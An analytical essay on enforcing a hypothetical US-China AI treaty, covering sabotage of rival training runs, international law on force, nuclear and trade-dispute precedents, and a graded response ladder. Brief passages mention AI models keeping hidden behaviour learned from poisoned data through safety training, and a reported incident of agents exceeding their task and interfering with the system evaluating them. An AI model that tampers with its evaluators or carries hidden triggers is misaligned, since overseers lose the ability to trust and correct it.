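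Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a different problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. If a state would lose only its AI project to sabotage, and would also lose it by giving in to the threat, it may as well try. Suppose B spends $310 million on chips and thinks superintelligence would be worth $1 trillion. It would gain on average by trying even with a 1 in 3,000 chance of finishing before A stopped it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make B spend money on defences and steer it towards less risky research. MIRI concludes that the threat would have to include punishment beyond the loss of the project, which brings a greater risk of war.

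### Escalation between nuclear powers

In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Governments also regard training a model as a normal activity and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage, so the attacker would look like the aggressor.

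Hendrycks and Khoja expect those attitudes to change once officials understand superintelligence. They compare the situation to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that rational states will escalate anyway if they race without cooperating, so it is better to have an agreed set of steps. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage, but also as high under an American government project to win the race. They rate it as low only under an internationally agreed halt.

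Other proposals try to make sabotage less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making a country's AI industry better able to withstand attack, so that a rival gains less by attacking. The scheme proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, works only if projects stay vulnerable. Resilience makes more sense for a state that is keeping the rules, because a state that is breaking them would be fortifying a secret site.

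### When sabotage becomes a use of force

A state that damages another state's data centre may violate up to three rules of international law: respect for sovereignty, the ban on intervening in another state's affairs and the ban on the use of force.

Governments disagree most about sovereignty. France and the African Union object to any unauthorised access, while Britain does not. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) places most Western governments and Japan between these positions. They look at the effects, such as physical damage, lost functionality or interference with government work. The United States has avoided a clear position, which keeps its officials free to enter other countries' networks but leaves them with no clear legal complaint if somebody steals or corrupts an American model without visible damage.

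A state commits a forbidden intervention when it coerces another state over a matter that international law leaves to the other state's choice. The third rule, the UN Charter's ban on force, covers bombing and probably also cyber operations that cause similar destruction.

| Operation against B's data centre | Breach of sovereignty? | Forbidden intervention? | Use of force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying plans or model files | Yes for France and the African Union, no for states that look at effects | Probably not | No |
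| Corrupting the training data | Yes for France and the African Union, disputed among the others | Perhaps, if A means to dictate B's policy | Unlikely |
| Locking the chips for a month | Yes for both groups | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Wrecking the chips through their software | Yes for both groups | Probably | Probably, if the damage is serious |
| Bombing the building | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fullest legal analysis of sabotage against AI development is by the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen. In a summary published in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they consider what the United States could lawfully do to the data that China uses to train AI. They conclude that corrupting the data would be unlikely to count as a use of force, and that a carefully limited operation might not be a prohibited intervention either. But they find that China's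 AI research is extremely unlikely to count as an armed attack, which rules out self-defence, and that in most cases it breaks no rule that would justify countermeasures. The United States could therefore act only in ways that are lawful without either justification.

A binding AI agreement would change part of this analysis. Once B has promised not to train above 10^24 FLOP, international law no longer leaves that choice to B alone, which weakens the case that A is intervening. B's breach also gives A a possible ground for countermeasures. Countermeasures still may not involve force, so A could lock the chips but not blow them up.

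Secrecy is another difficulty, because a countermeasure normally requires notice and covert sabotage works only if B doesn't know about it. Britain said in 2018 that a state responding to a covert cyber intrusion need not always give notice, though not every government agrees. A secret operation also cannot persuade B to return to compliance if B thinks its equipment failed on its own.

Another risk of A covertly corrupting B's model is that B may deploy a dangerous system, believing it is sound. Kurosaki describes models that learn hidden behaviour from poisoned data and keep it through standard safety training. Openly shutting the model down avoids this risk.

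### Whether a training run can justify self-defence

Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe a bid for dominance. They argue that such a bid can be considered an act of war and that sabotage is self-defence.

Self-defence still requires an armed attack, or at least an imminent one. A finished model might give B the means to attack, but B might never use them. The danger that B loses control of the model fits the rule even less well, because an accident in B's laboratory is not an attack by B. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is stronger strategically than legally, and Corn and Jensen's conclusion is closer to the present law.

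The UN Security Council considered a similar claim in 1981. On 7 June that year Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel said it had acted in self-defence because Iraq would have used the reactor to make bombs. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter.

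Governments reacted less uniformly in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The United States told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence, several of its allies expressed support, and the Council condemned nobody. But the United States could have vetoed any condemnation, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the law has changed. Israel and Iran had also been attacking each other directly since 2024, so an attack on a training run in a country at peace would be harder to justify.

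### Protective Actions in the MIRI draft

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in *Time* that countries that had agreed to stop advanced AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Article XII of the MIRI draft, "Protective Actions", would make such strikes a treaty right.

Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as the sanctions and strikes on Iran, Stuxnet, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq (Operation Desert Fox) after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors. They think many agreements depend on a similar but unacknowledged threat, and that an explicit rule leaves more room to prevent abuse. Their safeguards have some large gaps.

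| Safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|
| A party must try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council first | The requirement lapses in an emergency, and a training run that takes days will usually look like one |
| The action must be necessary and proportionate | The attacker makes the first judgment, using its own intelligence |
| The attacker must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical" | The duty is subject to "mission requirements" |
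| The attacker may not seek territory, resources or a change of government | A campaign can grow after it has begun |
| The attacker must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping | It may delay publication for security reasons |
| The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards | The United States and China found the council, and nothing in Article XII makes a member stand aside when the council reviews its own attack |

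Scher and colleagues hope that the draft's short deadlines will let governments wait for the council's ruling before they act, but accept that no agreement can stop a state from acting if it believes its survival is at stake. Another version, Article XII of the draft published with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also have the council report its review to a conference of all the parties, so an attacker would at least have to answer to smaller members.

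A hidden cluster is a breach, but Article XII applies only if the breach is part of an attempt to build or use superintelligence. If B were training a translation model on its 10,000 chips, A could demand inspections and call for sanctions, but it could not send aircraft.

### Consent in advance, and states outside the agreement

Corn and Jensen list the consent of the affected state as an exception to the ban on force, alongside self-defence and Security Council authorisation. A treaty could try to use this exception by having every member consent in advance to certain attacks on its own territory.

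States have agreed in advance to let others intervene on their territory, with mixed results. In 1960 Cyprus signed a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey "take action" to restore its constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974 after a coup backed by Greece. The UN General Assembly called for foreign troops to leave, and lawyers still dispute whether "action" included force. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In January 2016 its leaders decided not to send troops to Burundi without its government's consent.

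A member can probably consent in advance to a precise and limited measure, such as a remote lock that inspectors may use on declared chips. It is much more doubtful that having signed the agreement would make a bombing lawful after the member's government had withdrawn its consent. Article XII doesn't expressly require members to consent, only to promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression.

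Advance consent provides no legal basis for acting against a country that never joined the agreement. As a precedent for keeping withdrawn states subject to Protective Actions, Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But those sanctions did not involve force, and the Security Council imposed them under powers that North Korea had accepted by joining the UN.

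The parties could ask the Council to authorise force against an outsider. If the United States and China led the agreement together, they would be less likely to veto the request, but Britain, France and Russia still could.

### What force did to nuclear programmes

The attack on Osirak destroyed the reactor, and Iraq never rebuilt it. But the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi documents and interviews, found that Iraq had no firm plan to build a bomb before the attack. Afterwards Saddam Hussein set up a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which did not require a reactor. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. The bombing therefore reduced the immediate risk but probably increased the risk in the longer term, though nobody can know what Iraq would have done with a working reactor.

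Israel's attack on a reactor in Syria in September 2007 had a better result. Syria denied that it had been building one, cleared the site and did not start again. The project was hard to replace because it depended on a single building and on North Korean help.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. The United States and Israel reportedly built it together. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around that time. American officials told reporters that the worm had set Iran's nuclear program back by up to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka found the evidence of a large effect inconclusive because Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the same period.

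In June 2025 Israeli and American strikes badly damaged the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. President Trump said they had "obliterated" the programme. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could be enriching again within months. Iran responded to the strikes by suspending cooperation with the agency, which reduced outside monitoring of the programme.

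The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Trump's main reason was to prevent an Iranian bomb. More than five months later, Jakes (2026) reported in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands* that officials and experts thought the war might have slowed the programme but had not stopped it. UN inspectors estimated in February that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That is roughly what Iran had before the first strikes, and with further processing it would be enough for nine or ten bombs. Iran has kept inspectors out of its most sensitive sites, so nobody outside the country knows exactly what has happened to the material.

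The attacks have not produced a settlement either. In July 2026 American intelligence agencies judged that strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). Ben Ari (2026) reported in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains* that by late August Iran was still disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz and the war was draining American military stocks. In September Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described alarm over another site, at Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike.

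Some experts still think the war gained useful time. Ephraim Asculai, who worked for Israel's atomic energy commission for decades, said in November 2026 that the strikes had significantly delayed Iran's nuclear programme, but that Isfahan remained a major threat and Iran had the resources to rebuild (Cohen 2026, *The threat from Isfahan*).

These cases suggest that force works best against one large, unfinished facility that the owner cannot easily replace, and less well against a programme that already has its material and trained staff. A finished AI model is even harder to destroy than a stock of uranium, because B can copy it. But advanced chips come from far fewer suppliers than centrifuge parts, so B might find a destroyed cluster harder to rebuild than a centrifuge plant. Hendrycks and Khoja's September 2025 comparison with Iran now supports the critics more than it did then.

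### When State A could justify sabotage

For sabotage to be lawful, A would have to prove that B had breached the treaty, choose a method that did not amount to a use of force, and normally demand compliance first. Locking the hidden chips for a month could meet these conditions, if A could get access to the chips. To bomb the site lawfully, A would need the Security Council's authorisation, valid consent from B, or an actual or imminent armed attack by B.

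Sabotage would work only if A knew where most of B's forbidden chips were and could keep B from replacing them. Timing also matters, because after the first 2.3 days A can only prevent a longer run.

Whether sabotage would be worth the risk depends on how dangerous that longer run is. Suppose that sabotage halves the danger from B's project, and that A considers a war with B as bad as an AI catastrophe. A should then go ahead only if the added chance of war is smaller than half the chance that the breach is real and ends in catastrophe.

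| A's estimate that the breach is real | Chance that a real project ends in catastrophe if A leaves it alone | Highest added risk of war worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 1 in 670 |
| 77% | 1% | 1 in 260 |
| 96% | 1% | 1 in 210 |
| 96% | 20% | 1 in 10 |

Better evidence alone changes the answer by a factor of about three. The danger of the project matters far more, and B's site is probably not very dangerous at first, because developers have already released models trained with more computing power than B's chips could supply in 90 days. The last row would become realistic only if B had found much better algorithms or had AI systems that could improve their own successors.

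At the end of the first week, A has some suspicious signals and unconvincing photographs. It cannot prove a breach, does not know what B is training and cannot reach the chips without entering B's territory or networks. If B is a nuclear power, A would find it hard to rule out even a 1 in 260 chance that an attack on B's soil would lead to war. A should therefore keep watching the site, press for the inspection and not attempt sabotage. It would have reason to reconsider if it both received proof of a dangerous project from an engineer at the site and could lock the chips openly, with a promise to unlock them once inspectors were inside.

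## Writing the response into the agreement

State A's first week went badly partly because the negotiators of its treaty with State B had not decided whether a 30% suspicion justified an inspection, how long the council could debate, or what B would lose by refusing an inspection. Negotiators can settle these points before anyone has cheated, when neither government knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused.

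| Clause | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Fact-finding body | Each side trusts only its own experts, as in the argument over yellow rain |
| Deadlines | The dispute drags on. The United States took five years to go from raising the 9M729 missile with Russia to declaring a material breach |
| Graded list of responses | A government has little to choose from between a protest and leaving the treaty |
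| Rule on who decides | The accused state, or a friend of it, blocks every step |
| Automatic triggers | Governments find reasons not to act, as Britain did over German rearmament in 1935 |
| Limits | The response outgrows the breach, as at Naulilaa |
| Conditions for lifting | The offender expects the penalties to stay whatever it does, so it has no reason to comply |

Negotiators have already written clauses like these for nuclear, trade and chemical-weapons disputes.

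### Snapback in the Iran nuclear deal

A *snapback* clause automatically restores suspended penalties unless somebody decides to stop them. In 2015 the United States and the Europeans were about to lift UN sanctions on Iran, and they expected Russia or China to veto any later attempt to bring them back.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) solved this by reversing the vote. Any state in the deal could notify the Council that another was in "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. Otherwise, six earlier sanctions resolutions applied again. A single veto by the United States, Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions. To prevent inaction from blocking the process, the Council's president had to propose the resolution if no member did so within ten days.

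The deal also set out steps to follow before notifying the Council. A joint commission of the participants had 15 days to settle a complaint, and foreign ministers had another 15. While the ministers talked, a three-member board, with one member from each side and one independent, could give a non-binding opinion, which the commission then had five days to consider. With the Council's 30 days, the process could take 65 days. That was short enough for a programme that needed about a year to produce material for a bomb, but in 65 days B's 10,000 hidden chips could do 28 times the training that the MIRI draft allows.

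The clause was first tested in August 2020, when the United States tried to trigger snapback although it had left the deal in 2018. It argued that it still could because the resolution listed it by name as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected the argument, and the sanctions stayed off. To close this gap in the drafting, a treaty should say whether a state that leaves, or stops keeping its own promises, can still use the clause.

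On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and Britain, known as the E3, triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. The notice in the E3's *Annexe à la lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025) describes each of them as acting individually, so a successful objection to one would not have blocked the others. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran cooperated with inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to talks. On 19 September four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions relief, nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (UN News, 2025). A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin, according to UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

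Russia had prepared its objections in advance. Polyanskiy (2025), in *Letter dated 11 August 2025*, an explanatory note from Russia's UN mission, made four main points:

- The deal did not define when the clock started, which days counted or how a dispute moved from one stage to the next.
- The Europeans had not completed the earlier steps. They said they had begun them in January 2020.
- They had broken the deal themselves, for instance by keeping sanctions that they were due to lift in October 2023.
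- The resolution contained no procedure for lifting the sanctions a second time.

The E3 (2025) replied that they had followed the procedure "to the letter". They have the better reading of the resolution, which requires only that a participant *believes* there has been a significant breach. But under the deal, the complaining state was also expected to describe its efforts to exhaust the earlier steps, so Russia's second point has some basis. The first and last points concern real faults in the drafting, whoever is right about the law.

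Russia and China still say the sanctions do not exist, and they can obstruct enforcement. The UN committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the committee held no meetings in the nine months to June 2026, and the two countries' opposition apparently kept it from approving eight proposed experts. In September The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported that it still had no chair. A week later Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the expert panel's mandate, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). France may now help set up a monitoring team outside the UN, as several governments did for North Korea.

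The reversed vote covered only the decision to restore the sanctions. Every later step needed ordinary agreement, so Russia and China could veto it again. An AI treaty could avoid this by naming the chair and the experts at the start and letting them serve until the parties agree on replacements.

### Trade retaliation with a cap

When a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) loses a case and does not change its policy, the winner needs the WTO's permission to retaliate by suspending trade concessions. The loser can dispute the amount of retaliation before arbitrators, but it cannot veto the request, because the WTO grants it unless every member, including the winner, agrees to refuse.

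Brazil used this procedure against American cotton subsidies. It complained in 2002 that the subsidies pushed down the world price, won in 2004 and again on appeal in 2005, and then had to prove that the United States had not fully complied. It asked to retaliate by more than $2 billion a year. In August 2009 the arbitrators allowed much less:

| Subsidy | Yearly cap on Brazil's retaliation |
|---|---|
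| Payments that lowered the world price | $147.3 million, for Brazil's share of the harm only |
| Guarantees on loans to foreign buyers | A formula that rose and fell with American use of the guarantees |
| Both together, on 2006 figures | $294.7 million |
| Both together, on 2008 figures | About $829 million |

The arbitrators also let Brazil suspend protection for American patents and copyrights once its retaliation passed a certain amount. This made the threat more credible, because high tariffs on American goods would have hurt Brazilian buyers too. In March 2010 Brazil published a list of tariffs, including 100% on cotton. In April, before they took effect, the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers and to change its loan guarantees. The United States stopped paying in 2013 and settled the case in 2014 with a final payment of $300 million.

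The cap kept the dispute from escalating, and Brazil never had to impose the tariffs. But the cap also meant the United States knew what it would cost to keep breaking the rules, and for several years it paid. That may be tolerable for cotton, but under an AI agreement a rich state could treat a capped penalty as a licence fee for a forbidden training run. The agreement should therefore also require the state to stop the run, and the penalty should grow while the breach continues.

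The arbitrators' formula is a more useful model. An AI treaty could lock one declared chip for every hidden one, so that a larger breach automatically brought a larger response.

A state that loses a WTO case can also, in effect, veto the ruling by appealing it. For years the United States blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeal body, which has had too few to hear cases since December 2019. It now has none, so an appeal leaves the case unresolved.

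### Referral under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article XII of the convention lists increasingly serious responses to a violation. The conference of all the parties can suspend the violator's rights under the convention, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, and bring especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent and suggest that the council in the MIRI draft could refer its recommendations to the UN in the same way.

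Syria became a test of the arrangement after it joined the convention in 2013, following a nerve-gas attack near Damascus. In October 2017 investigators from the UN and the convention's inspectorate blamed the Syrian government for another attack that April. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate the next month. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions over earlier chemical attacks.

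The parties then turned to the convention's own bodies, where nobody has a veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the inspectorate identify attackers. In April 2020 its team blamed the Syrian air force for three further attacks, and a year later the parties voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

The referral clause was of little use against a government with a protector on the Security Council, and the United States and China could each protect themselves there. The majority vote worked better, though it took almost three years and losing its vote did Syria little harm. Suspension from an AI agreement could be a stronger penalty, because membership could bring chips and computing time as well as a vote.

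### A council that the accused can block

The MIRI draft's Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The state under inspection must also approve the inspectors, which gives it another chance to delay.

The draft has a better default for training runs between the two thresholds than for challenge inspections. A run cannot start until an American and a Chinese inspector on the site have both approved it in writing, whereas disagreement over a challenge inspection leaves the suspected site closed to inspectors.

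The negotiators could change the rule in several ways, and the effect depends on the size of the council.

| Rule for approving an inspection | Council of A and B | Council of A, B and five others |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, as in the draft | B can block it | B or any friend of B can block it |
| Consensus without the accused | A decides alone | Any friend of B can block it |
| Inspection goes ahead unless all members vote to stop it | A decides alone | A can always get its inspection |
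| Independent panel decides | Neither A nor B can block it | Neither A nor B can block it |

With two members, excluding the accused and reversing the vote both let the accuser decide alone. That is acceptable for an inspection, because a mistaken one does limited harm, the draft already caps inspections at 20 a year in each country, and B would have the same right against A. It would not be acceptable for a penalty, because A could then punish B on a 30% suspicion.

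Penalties therefore need an independent panel, and a larger panel can be more accurate. Suppose A and B each appoint one member who always votes for their own side, and each neutral expert judges a case correctly 80% of the time. The two appointees' votes cancel out, so the neutral members decide by majority. A panel of three has one neutral member and is right 80% of the time. A panel of five has three, and if they judge independently, the panel is right 0.8^3 + 3 × 0.8^2 × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time.

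The United States and Iran accepted a panel of this kind in their 1981 settlement of the embassy hostage crisis. Each appointed three members of a claims tribunal in The Hague, and those six chose three more. An outside authority could choose if they failed to agree. An AI treaty needs the same safeguard, or B could paralyse the panel by refusing to appoint anyone.

Washington and Beijing might still refuse to let outsiders judge them. They would probably find it easier to accept a panel that answers only factual questions, such as whether a building contains more than 16 H100-equivalents. The treaty's own list of responses would then determine the consequences.

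### What should happen automatically

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes agreeing on warning signs instead of a speed limit. If a sign appeared, developers would pause particular kinds of work before reaching the dangerous capability. Examples include AI systems doing much more AI research by themselves and a sharp rise in chip use.

Some of these signs are easier to use than others. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to argue about whether a model's attempts to manipulate its tests had become "increasingly sophisticated", another of Wagman's examples. An automatic trigger should depend on something both sides can check, such as a missed deadline, a refused inspection or a gap in the chip register.

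Even those triggers will sometimes misfire. If a counting error sets one off in 2% of months, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 1 − 0.98^120, or about 91%. Automatic responses should therefore be small, reversible and temporary, and anything permanent should wait for the panel.

### Pledges made in advance

A government can also make its promise more believable by giving the other side something to hold before any dispute begins.

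**Deposits.** Each party could pay money into an account in a neutral country and lose some of it if the panel finds a breach. The 1981 settlement similarly set aside $1 billion of Iran's money in an account in the Netherlands to pay the tribunal's awards to Americans, and Iran had to top up the account when it fell below $500 million. Suppose cheating would earn B $120 million and B has a 60% chance of being caught. A deposit of $200 million would cancel the expected gain, since 60% of $200 million is $120 million. If B thought the project was worth $1 trillion, the deposit would have to be about $1.7 trillion, which no government would pay, so deposits are useful only against commercial cheating.

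**Chips held abroad.** Scher and colleagues list moving important data centres to other countries as an option. A and B could also host some of each other's chips. Each country's engineers could still use its chips remotely, but the host might spy on the work or seize the chips in an unrelated dispute. A neutral host would reduce both risks. Seizing B's chips would punish B but leave its hidden cluster running.

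**Mutual off-switches.** The draft lists remote deactivation among its verification methods, so that the council could disable chips whose use it could not verify, though hidden chips would have no switch. Under the consensus rule, B could veto the disabling of its own chips. If A alone controlled the switch, B could not veto its use, but mistakes would be expensive. At $2 an hour per chip, locking 100,000 H100s for a week by mistake would cost B about $34 million in replacement computing, not counting the harm to hospitals and companies that lost service. The treaty could require a day's notice and allow chips to be locked but not permanently damaged.

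**AI agents that obey the treaty.** *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states build their AI agents to follow instructions except where an action would break a named treaty. If B used such agents to run its data centres, the agents would refuse to help start a forbidden run. The article argues that this could reduce the need for intrusive monitoring, stop agents from exploiting loopholes and help guarantee promised benefits. It favours treating the agents' acts as the acts of the state that deploys them.

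This pledge is the hardest of the four to check. A would have to know that B used the treaty-following agents for everything that mattered and had not kept an unrestricted copy. The agents would also have to read the treaty correctly and resist their operators' attempts to retrain or trick them, which developers cannot yet guarantee. Wagman describes an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. For now, treaty-following agents could add to inspections but not replace them.

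### How a response ends

Article 53 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility requires an injured state to end its countermeasures once the breaching state has complied, but it does not specify who judges compliance. The injured state might keep finding reasons to continue, and the breaching state might declare itself compliant after a token gesture.

Resolution 2231 handled this well the first time. The old sanctions ended when the International Atomic Energy Agency reported to the Council that Iran had taken a list of specified steps, and the Council did not have to vote again. The reversed vote made it easy to restore those sanctions, but lifting them again takes a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France can veto. Diplomacy could still end the sanctions, as the American delegate told the Council in September 2025, but Iran would have to satisfy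 all three governments without a list of steps to follow.

An AI treaty should let an inspectors' report end a penalty as well as begin one. The steps B must take to have a penalty lifted should be ones that inspectors can confirm, such as moving hidden chips into a monitored hall. B could never prove that it had deleted every copy of a model, so the treaty could instead require it to hand over its training logs, let inspectors interview its engineers and accept extra monitoring for a year. The monitoring should be a separate duty, so that A can lift the penalty even if it still distrusts B.

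Staged relief gives B a reason to return fully to compliance. If A has locked 10,000 of B's declared chips, it might unlock half when inspectors seal the hidden ones and the rest after three months without another violation. If B cheated again within a year, A would immediately lock all 10,000 again.

The treaty also has to discourage B from retaliating. A lawful countermeasure gives B no right to respond with one of its own, but B will usually say that A's measure is unlawful. The treaty could require B to take that complaint to the panel and keep its other promises in the meantime. If the panel ruled for B, A would pay compensation from its deposit. Keeping the first response small also helps. Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat any restored sanctions as grounds to stop complying with the deal, and snapback restored all of them at once, which left Iran's counterparts with little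 to withhold next.

### A response ladder for A and B

The ladder below assumes that A and B have each deposited $200 million and appointed one member of a five-person panel. The other three members come from neutral countries, and all five serve until replaced. Deadlines are counted in clock hours from when a complaint reaches an office that each government staffs day and night.

| Trigger | What follows | Who decides | When it ends |
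|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Suspicion.** A party names a site and gives its evidence | The host explains itself and admits inspectors within 24 hours, and the other side may watch the exits | The complaining party, up to 20 times a year | When the inspectors report |
| **2. Refusal.** Inspectors are still outside after 24 hours | Deliveries of promised chips stop, and inspectors lock as many declared chips as the complaint alleges, up to 10,000 | Nobody, because it is automatic | When the inspectors get in, or after 30 days unless the panel renews it |
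| **3. Hidden cluster.** The panel finds more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitoring | Inspectors seal the hidden chips, one declared chip stays locked for each of them, and the host loses up to half its deposit | The panel, on the facts only | Half the lock ends when the chips are under seal, the rest after 90 days without a violation |
| **4. Forbidden run.** The panel finds training above 10^24 FLOP | The host gives up the hidden chips, its training logs and the rest of its deposit, and accepts extra monitoring | The panel, on the facts only | After 12 months without a violation |
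| **5. Defiance.** The host has not carried out step 3 or 4 within 14 days | Any party may withhold treaty benefits, apply the sanctions listed in an annex and refer the case to the UN | Each party for itself | Within seven days of an inspectors' report that the host has complied |

The ladder omits force, which general international law still governs. The host agrees to the locks in advance, so A does not need to justify them as countermeasures. B could expel the inspectors who apply the locks, so the declared chips should run on short licences that expire unless renewed.

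If A files its complaint at 9 a.m. on Monday, B must open the building by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. By then a run that began on Monday morning would be less than halfway to the ceiling, and inspectors could stop it. If B refuses, the hidden run still crosses the ceiling on Wednesday afternoon. But by Tuesday A has a proven refusal instead of a 30% suspicion, and B is losing about $480,000 a day in locked chips. If the building is a cryptocurrency mine, B can show the inspectors round, and A has used one of its 20 inspections.
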